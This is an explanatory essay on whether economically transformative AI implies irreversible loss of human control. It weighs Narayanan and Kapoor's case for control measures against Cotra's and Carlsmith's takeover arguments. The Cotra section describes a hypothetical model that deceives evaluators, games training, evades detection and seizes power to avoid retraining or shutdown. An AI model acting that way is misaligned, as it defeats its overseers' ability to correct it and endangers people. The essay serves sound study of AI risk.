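# Does economically transformative AI imply an irreversible loss of human control?

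## What transformative AI and loss of control mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct or correct AI systems or the institutions that run on them. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed almost everything about how people lived, but people still made the laws, commanded the armies and owned the land. Many arguments for catastrophic risk conclude that transformative AI will lead humans to lose control permanently, and these arguments must rest on something besides the size of the change.

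### The size of the change

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation (it has since changed its name) that in 2016 planned to make risks from advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. On the rough one, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought that this left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

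- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for a transition on that scale.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and for roughly what a human worker costs, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

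Neither version strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a broad term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually every domain of interest, but transformative AI might exceed them in only a few. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

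AI must have a very large effect to count as transformative. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

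In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) still found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of the important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant by the term.

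The rough definition depends only on AI's effects, not on what goals an AI system has or how much it does without human direction. The change can also go in either direction. Muehlhauser's measures rose after the Industrial Revolution, but an equally large fall would also meet the definition.

The detailed definition is partly about ability. Its alternatives on science and jobs depend on what AI systems could do unaided, and it mentions autonomous weapons by name. But a system that needs no help can still follow orders. It could do all the work of a pharmaceutical laboratory and still work only on the diseases its owners picked. Karnofsky also noted that systems able to work unaided might not do so, because human scientists working with them could make faster progress. He left risk for later, apart from remarking that the benefits and risks of transformative AI could differ from those of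 superintelligence, so his definition can't be taken to imply a loss of control.

### Control, and what it takes to lose it

"Loss of control" is a much less settled term. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from open sources, quotes an AI policy practitioner who found it "poorly defined to date"; even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically qualifies. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that the problem arises because most writers on the subject discuss losing control without first establishing what it is.

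Their own definition has two halves. To be in control is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Each condition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating was not in control of winning, because the result owed everything to chance. A person or group who sets goals also needs four things in order to count as being in control:

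- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (engineers call this requisite variety);
- subordinates and subsystems whose own goals fit the overall one well enough.

Chin and colleagues describe control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what kind of future people live in. They give a good example of humanity exercising this capacity without a central authority. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans worked, and the layer began to recover.

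Control is therefore always relative to someone and to some level of goals. If a delivery driver steals the van, the driver is in control of it and the company is not. It also follows that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, courts lose some control when they receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine. Conversely, people might lack direct control over an AI system but keep control of the food supply, the courts and whatever else they care about.

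The definition is too broad for arguments about catastrophe, because Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control. Those arguments need the narrower sense given at the start, in which humanity, rather than one company or one government, loses the power to direct or correct AI systems and the institutions that depend on them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the related term "disempowerment" for humans becoming unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", whether they stay well off (relative disempowerment) or can no longer meet basic needs (absolute disempowerment). *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the word much more narrowly, for what happens to individual users within single conversations with an AI assistant. For example, a user is disempowered in this sense if a chatbot nudges them into submitting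 a public comment that does not reflect their values, even though they keep every capacity they had. Findings about such conversations may be worrying in themselves, but they do not measure whether humanity still has control.

### Who is in charge afterwards

Writers often run together three quite different worlds in which most people have lost their say.

In one form of loss of control, AI systems are in charge. The most extreme version is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human resistance or without humans knowing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys the literature, records the term "control inversion" for this, meaning that the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

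In another scenario, a few humans are in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways this could happen, including militaries and bureaucracies made up of loyal machines, which could make coups more likely, and an early economic lead that widens as growth speeds up. This world could be dreadful, but somebody in it is directing the AI systems, which may be doing exactly what their owners tell them. Most of humanity has lost power to other humans. This is not loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, which is AI systems operating outside *anyone's* control.

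It is also possible that nobody ends up in charge. Companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors do, until no person or machine directs the overall outcome. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of erosion of human influence gradual disempowerment, and they stress that it requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. They also think a great deal of power might effectively pass to the machines along the way, even if nothing seizes it at any particular moment, so the boundary with rule by AI is blurry.

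The distinction matters because evidence for one of these scenarios is often poor evidence for another. An experiment in which an AI system disobeys its operator is evidence about AI takeover, but it reveals little about the risk of coups by people whose AI systems obey them perfectly. A fall in workers' share of income might be an early sign that a few owners, or nobody, will end up in control, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will disobey people.

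### What "irreversible" adds

The conclusion of the catastrophic argument is that humans lose control and cannot get it back. The claim that they cannot get it back needs its own support, because a loss of control could also be an accident that lasts only a week.

Some definitions of loss of control build in permanence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts something as a loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between these two cases, because a response team can still act if regaining control is possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible. They prefer to score events separately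 for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This approach seems clearer because a disaster can be enormous but still recoverable.

Their own worst category, however, uses human extinction as its example, and they left disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers disempowerment, in which humans might stay numerous and prosperous but have no real influence over where civilisation goes. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost that influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. This requires people to lose the ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates; AI doing a job that people used to do is not enough. "Lock-in" is the usual term for some feature of society becoming so fixed that later generations cannot change it.

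There is a trap here. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make "practically irreversible change" part of transformative AI at every level, by which they mean change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources available. It is tempting to reason that transformative AI is irreversible by definition, so that any loss of control it brings must be irreversible too. But the word is doing two jobs. Electricity is practically irreversible, because removing it now would very likely cost a catastrophic number of lives. People nevertheless decide where the power lines go, what the safety rules are and which stations to close. A society can be unable to go back and perfectly able to steer. (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone even suggest that advanced AI could undo some changes that had looked irreversible before.)

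### The inference and its missing premises

Stripped down, the argument is this.

The premise is that AI will cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The conclusion is that humans will permanently lose the ability to direct or correct AI systems and the institutions that run on them.

The argument from transformative AI to an irreversible loss of human control is invalid, because its premise could be true and its conclusion false. Suppose Karnofsky's science system advances technology as the Industrial Revolution did, while laboratories choose its research questions, governments regulate what it produces, and either can switch it off. This scenario involves no contradiction, and in it AI is transformative but humans keep control.

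That does not make the story likely. Transformative AI might still make losing control much more likely, and most people who argue from transformative AI to loss of control presumably mean this. But the increase would then have to come from some further fact about the AI or about society, and it is fair to ask what that fact is.

Inferring loss of control from transformative AI may feel natural partly because the converse nearly holds. If humans permanently lost control to AI, that would surely be a transition as significant as the Industrial Revolution, so practically every scenario with such a loss also involves transformative AI. It does not follow that humans lose control in most scenarios with transformative AI.

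Five candidates could fill the gap:

- **Agency.** The AI systems that bring about the change are agents, meaning that they plan and act over many steps towards a goal with little human direction.
- **Misalignment.** What those systems pursue differs from what their developers or users intend, by enough that they act against correction.
- **Replacement of labour.** AI takes over the work for which economies and states now need people, and people lose the influence that came with being needed.
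- **Speed.** The change outruns the ability of people and institutions to see what is happening and respond.
- **Permanence.** Whatever humans lose, they have no realistic way of regaining.

An argument that transformative AI leads to irreversible loss of control does not need all five premises. Agency and misalignment together could produce a takeover even in an economy that still employed everyone. The replacement of labour could leave humans with little influence even if every AI system did as its owner asked. Speed makes either route harder to stop. Every version of the argument needs permanence, because the conclusion is that the loss of control is irreversible.

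Karnofsky's detailed definition partly supports the premise about labour. AI that could do most jobs at human cost could replace most workers, so someone using that alternative, rather than the one about science, starts closer to the conclusion. But this ability doesn't mean that AI will actually replace workers, or that a loss of political power would follow if it did.

People who accept that AI will transform the economy disagree about what else, if anything, would have to happen for humans to lose control. Some think humans will stay in control unless something else goes wrong, and they want evidence that it will. Others expect AI systems capable of such a change to be misaligned agents that would probably take over. Ajeya Cotra argues for this view, using a narrower definition of transformative AI than Karnofsky's. Kulveit and colleagues think that replacing human labour and judgment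 is enough to cause the loss of control, and that aligning individual AI systems would not prevent it.

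## The view that great economic change leaves humans in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world while humans stay in control. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had already asked in 2018 what follows from the claim that AI will be enormously important.

### Importance and leverage

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to the effective altruism movement, Garfinkel doubted that working on AI must be a good way to shape the long-run future. He thought the argument for this had intuitive appeal, and he largely accepted its premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will make their world very different from today's, and AI stands out among technologies.

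Electricity, the steam engine and the wheel changed a great deal, but it is hard to think of anything that people involved early on could have done to improve the results in a predictable and lasting way. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people alive now would have had little idea where to begin. He lacked what Garfinkel calls leverage. To have leverage over the future, a person must find something whose outcome is still undecided and will probably last, and must be able to tell the good outcomes from the bad ones in advance.

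Work on AI might have a large long-term effect if AI could do lasting harm that such work could help prevent. Garfinkel considered three ways this harm could happen (instability, lock-in and accidents) and found a gap in the argument for each.

Instability mainly means war between great powers. As countries compete for AI's economic and military benefits, the balance of power may shift, new weapons may favour attackers, and governments may misread what their rivals are doing. Garfinkel took this risk seriously, but he thought there was too little research for anyone to tell how worried to be. Instability also has to be extreme to matter for centuries. A mid-sized war might have little effect on the distant future, though Garfinkel admitted that this was a callous way to think.

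The design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War still shape the world, and decisions about AI might be locked in for even longer. Some choices about major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but Garfinkel could think of few others that had lasted for even hundreds, and people could rarely have predicted which outcome would be good. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even if progress was quick.

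Accidents were the route that people had written about most. In the standard story, which Garfinkel traced mainly to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to make them. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect the sudden jump. He also pointed out that machine learning tends to work in the opposite order: developers choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable under it. Nor does the difficulty of writing down what humans want show that a machine can't learn it. Nobody can specify exactly how to recognise a face, but systems learn to do it. (This answers only part of the worry, because a system could learn what people want and still pursue something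 else.)

Garfinkel said that none of his objections were decisive, and he still thought AI safety and governance better areas to work in than most.

He was advising people on where to put their money and careers, and only part of his point applies to control. If AI were certain to end human control whatever anyone did, nobody would have any leverage, yet humans would still lose control. The Englishman is also an awkward example, because nobody set the course of the Industrial Revolution. Humans arguably didn't control it in Chin and colleagues' sense, which requires people to reliably achieve goals they have set. But people kept the ability to respond through governments and courts that humans still ran.

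The gaps carry over better. Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in, in particular, apply directly to the premise that a loss of control would be permanent.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel gave a more direct reason to think that humans might cope. If AI improves gradually, institutions have time to prepare, and people will probably see small safety failures before catastrophic ones. But he also noted that people saw climate change coming and still haven't dealt with it adequately.

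Garfinkel (2023), in the handbook chapter *The impact of artificial intelligence*, gives a historical reason to expect gradual change. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer, find uses throughout the economy. They typically transform economies, armies and politics, but frictions make the change very gradual and staggered. But if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, Garfinkel thinks the closest parallels are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Electricity and computers did not replace labour on that scale, so their slow spread is weaker evidence about an AI that does.

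### A transformation that people can steer

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes a much fuller case for continued human control. Its title has misled many readers, because the essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote published in the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". They therefore accept the catastrophic argument's premise that AI will be transformative, but reject its conclusion that humans will lose control. Their view is also a recommendation, since they describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of".

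Their forecast distinguishes four stages between a laboratory result and a changed economy. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products. Diffusion is the wider social process, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

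Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The benefits took about forty years to arrive, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they trained and organised workers. Narayanan thinks this kind of adaptation will take decades for AI too, and has not really started even in software engineering, where AI is already popular.

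Testing further slows deployment where mistakes can hurt people. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't yet known when a prediction would be useful. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of a comparable process of learning from experience, because nobody could safely put large numbers of early versions on the road.

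This matters for control because, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the long chain from capability to social effect gives people many points at which to intervene. This partly solves the Englishman's problem. He could not have foreseen electricity, but he didn't need to, provided that people later could see what industry was doing and change the rules. Their preferred policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harms, including ones nobody predicted.

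### Keeping capability from becoming power

Slow diffusion gives people time, but it doesn't explain how they would control a very capable AI system. To explain that, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence fear that more capable systems will gain more power and that humans will then lose control of them. They mostly assume that very capable systems will get power, so they try to make sure those systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. For instance, a system could be superb at finding flaws in software but have no money, accounts or network access to exploit them.

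Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided humans. Modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their distant ancestors, whose biology was barely different. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. AI acting alone has the advantage in chess because speed matters so much there, but they think such exceptions are rare. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is important because an AI system that could talk its operators into anything would get past many of the controls they propose.

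Those controls are familiar from other kinds of engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to leave safety to the AI system's own values. They don't want a human to approve every action either, since that throws away most of the benefit of automation. Many methods lie between these extremes:

- Auditors test a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring alerts people when it departs from expected behaviour.
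- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges arranged after automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Designers make consequential actions reversible, so that a person can undo them.

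On this view, more and more human work consists of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. Narayanan compares this work to that of a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but decides where the load goes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Narayanan's keynote gives some evidence for this. His team measured the reliability of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Reliability includes things that an average score hides, such as whether an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of its tasks or fails unpredictably at any of them. Only the first kind is much use to a company that wants to run an agent unsupervised. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only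 five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, companies can't have an agent that is general-purpose, automated and fit for high-stakes work all at once.

This is a good reason for companies to keep people in charge today, but it applies only while AI systems are unreliable. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will improve, and as it does, a company loses less by letting the system run unattended.

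Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could determine whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The term doesn't refer to how large the risk is if it turns out to be real.

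They doubt it mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

This works for a system that misbehaves openly. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, other AI systems can help detect deception, and many defences are outside the model. In the September 2025 guide they go further, saying that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is plausible if people with AI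 tools stay roughly level with the systems they oversee, but if they fall behind, it's much less clear that the checks would hold.

### Fast adopters and competitive pressure

The main reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Its members expect such recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and they call this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

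They also think Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters. A hospital takes years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT right away. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of doctors' AI use is mundane, like transcribing notes, and that only about 12% of doctors in a 2024 American Medical Association survey reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

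The argument about doctors may not matter much, because the AI Futures Project's scenario depends on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, are extremely good at using AI and can start using their latest models at once. A few developers could therefore have enormously capable systems while most firms were still working out how to use the previous generation. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

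On self-improvement, they answer that the real bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and an AI system can't avoid those trials by improving its own code. Narayanan adds in the keynote that "recursive self-improvement" could mean very different things, from software that tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work to replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with qualities that a computer can verify, such as speed and efficiency.

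This argument is a strong answer to the claim that a laboratory breakthrough would transform the economy overnight, but it is a weaker reason to expect humans to stay in control. Drug trials and the reorganisation of law firms can delay AI's economic effects, but an AI system that escaped from its developer wouldn't have to wait for them, and neither would officials who used AI to entrench themselves.

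Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point about deliberate misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Protection from misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence, which they would improve by screening orders for synthetic DNA and by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws. They put less faith in restricting access to powerful models, because models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they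 think governments have so far done too little.

Even among ordinary firms, if human checks take time and money, a firm that removes them may outcompete one that keeps them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they say that human approval of every decision would either become a formality or lose out to a less safe alternative. Competition could also weaken their milder checks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can stop companies from racing to cut corners on safety, as it did with American steamboat and meatpacking firms by making them bear the costs. They add that safety can be good for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media went differently. Harm to a society from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to prove than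 a car crash, so customers and regulators put little pressure on the companies. A gradual handover of decisions to AI looks more like the social media case, because each step might save money and nobody could identify the one that did the damage.

In the keynote, Narayanan considers the extreme version of this, a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He calls it "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. His view is surprisingly close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who also think that aligning each system would not be enough. Unlike them, he thinks people can refuse to let this future happen. He says that this will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work, so in his account humans keep control partly through their own efforts.

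### Where the forecast stops

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. They agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

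The statement also defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans and faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* group agrees that AI will be a normal technology until roughly when strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides still disagree about how soon strong AGI will come and whether anything except alignment would control it. The *AI 2027* group expects other controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

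Narayanan and Kapoor limited their forecast from the start. They compared themselves to people at the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They have since acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

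Narayanan and Kapoor do not forecast that humans will keep control permanently. Even if strong AGI arrives slowly and their framework keeps working along the way, they think the eventual outcome is too distant to foresee or plan for.

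## The view that misaligned agents turn transformation into takeover

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who then worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, argues that the most straightforward way to build transformative AI probably ends with AI systems seizing power unless developers take specific steps to prevent it. Her argument supplies two premises missing from the inference from transformative AI to irreversible loss of control, agency and misalignment. Her definition of transformative AI already includes speed.

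### A faster kind of transformation

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future "via an explosion in science and technology R&D". In her scenario, AI packs decades of innovation into months, and technologies such as self-replicating space probes become possible within a few years. Karnofsky's rough definition doesn't specify how fast the change must happen, so AI that changed the world as much as steam power did, over as many decades, would qualify. Someone could therefore agree that AI will be transformative in Karnofsky's sense and still reject Cotra's starting point, as Narayanan and Kapoor roughly do.

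Her conclusion also depends on three assumptions:

- AI companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can, and they don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they were inclined to.
- The training method scales far. Cotra calls the method human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains one large neural network on many kinds of work and rewards it according to human judgments and other measures of performance. She assumes that larger networks and harder tasks are enough to produce models that can advance science on their own.
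- The safety effort is naive. Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

If all three hold, Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She assumes that companies will race forward and that their safety effort will be naive, but she doesn't claim that either will happen. She makes these assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions, so that people can then discuss which precautions might work. She does find it plausible that the training method scales far, though she doesn't defend this in the essay.

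She isn't very hopeful about the conditions, though. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for it, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. The least cautious developers would then be in front, and other developers' caution wouldn't help much.

### From training to seizing power

Cotra presents the argument as a story about a company called Magma and a model called Alex. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it does more of whatever earns reward. The tasks include mathematics puzzles, programming and business advice, and people do much of the scoring.

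By the end, Alex is broadly competent, as Magma wanted. It has two abilities that a research scientist needs: it reacts sensibly to situations it never encountered in training, and it can make creative plans for difficult long-term goals.

Alex also understands its own training, which Cotra calls situational awareness. It can read about machine learning, some of its work is on models much like itself, and it learns something from every score about what human evaluators like. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

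Human evaluators make mistakes, and Alex can learn to exploit those mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have earned more reward by lying about this than by telling the truth. Modern evaluators presumably have blind spots too, so a model that flatters them, or cuts corners where they don't look, will sometimes score higher than an honest one. Training therefore pushes Alex towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as safe and helpful as possible, and deceiving people when that earns more reward.

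Better evaluators would change which deceptions are rewarded, but they wouldn't make honesty the best strategy. If Magma sets traps in which lying seems likely to be rewarded and then punishes the lies, Alex does better by learning to recognise traps. Honesty could at most match the strategy of doing whatever earns the most reward, and only if Magma removed every case in which Alex could see that deceit would be rewarded. None of this does much harm in the laboratory, and students, advertisers and politicians manipulate their audiences too.

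Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies design better chips, earn money that buys more chips and improve their own software, so they soon become smarter and more numerous. Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for crude results such as rising profits. Humans have lost a good deal of control by now, although no copy of Alex has openly resisted anyone.

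Cotra thinks Alex would eventually seize power, whatever goal it ended up with. If it pursues reward, people will never give it the maximum all the time, because training works only if better results earn more. At some point Alex will get more reward by taking over the data centre that records the rewards, or by coercing the people who award them. Alex may instead pursue something else, just as humans came to want many things besides spreading their genes. It would then probably get more of what it wants if nobody could retrain it or shut it down.

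This also explains why the loss of control would be permanent. Alex would have little use for power that humans could easily take back, so it would defend what it had seized, by killing people if necessary.

Cotra grants that Alex may be more likely to want to help people than to have a random goal, because a drive to help would have earned reward early in training. But a benevolent Alex would have lost reward whenever honesty displeased its evaluators, so it too would have had to play the training game. In the laboratory it would behave exactly like an Alex with some other goal, and Magma would have no particular reason to expect the benevolent one. Some people suggest that Alex might have moral scruples, since psychopaths are rare among humans. Cotra replies that people under the near-absolute control of a group that doesn't share their values wouldn't have to be psychopaths to revolt.

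If Magma caught a copy of Alex trying to seize control, the obvious response would be to penalise it. Alex would learn to avoid attempts that people can detect and punish. But nobody could punish Alex after a successful coup, so Cotra expects the penalties mainly to make Alex more patient.

A safe model and a model playing the training game would both pass their safety tests, which is a problem for this argument. Researchers can't give a model a real opportunity to overthrow civilisation and watch what it does, and a clever model might recognise a fake one. Cotra acknowledges that people on both sides cite the same mostly harmless cases of models gaming their rewards and draw opposite conclusions. Misbehaviour by current systems supports the claim that training can reward deceit, but it is much weaker evidence that occasional deceit would turn into a coup.

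Cotra considers the story of Alex less likely than one in which capabilities grow more slowly, different models specialise, and companies train them continually on real work. She thinks the argument mostly applies there too, but that developers would have substantially more time to find safer methods and to practise on weaker models. Eric Drexler has proposed spreading general planning ability across many AI services, none of which plans well outside its own field. Cotra accepts that transformative AI might come about in some such way, but she doesn't think that human feedback on diverse tasks would lead to such a system.

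### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), who also worked at Open Philanthropy, makes a more general case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and puts less weight on sudden leaps in capability. He also reverses the order of events in the catastrophic argument, treating a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution as "the result, not the cause" of AI disempowering everyone. He asks whether one particular type of AI system would lead to catastrophe, and such a system need not have sped up economic growth first.

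The systems he has in mind combine three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. And they have strategic awareness, so they could predict the effects of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

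Carlsmith thinks misaligned agents are dangerous in a way that other technology isn't. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a misaligned agent would also have a reason to gain power and work against the people trying to stop it, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective. He finds it much harder to see how a system that didn't seek power could do as much damage before people noticed and contained it.

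His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways when deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, such as a trillion dollars of damage in total.
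5. This grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future of civilisation could realistically be.

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build. Multiplied together, these give about 21% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208). His estimate for the whole argument was about 5%, which implies roughly a 24% chance (0.05 ÷ 0.208) that high-impact power-seeking, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe would all follow if the first three conditions held.

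Someone in 2021 who was certain that these systems would be feasible and in demand, but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else, would have put the risk at about 10%, double Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith gave those two premises a joint probability of 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and 0.05 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.10. The other premises reduce the risk by a factor of ten. On these numbers, most of the argument's uncertainty was about whether the agents would be misaligned in practice and whether people could stop them, and much less was about whether AI would become powerful.

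Carlsmith's 40% reflects a distinction between two standards of alignment. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any conditions. Building one that avoids doing so in the conditions it encounters might be much easier, since developers can limit its capabilities, monitor it and control its circumstances.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the revision doesn't give new probabilities for the individual premises, but if those for feasibility and demand hadn't changed, the conditional figure would have risen to more than 19%.

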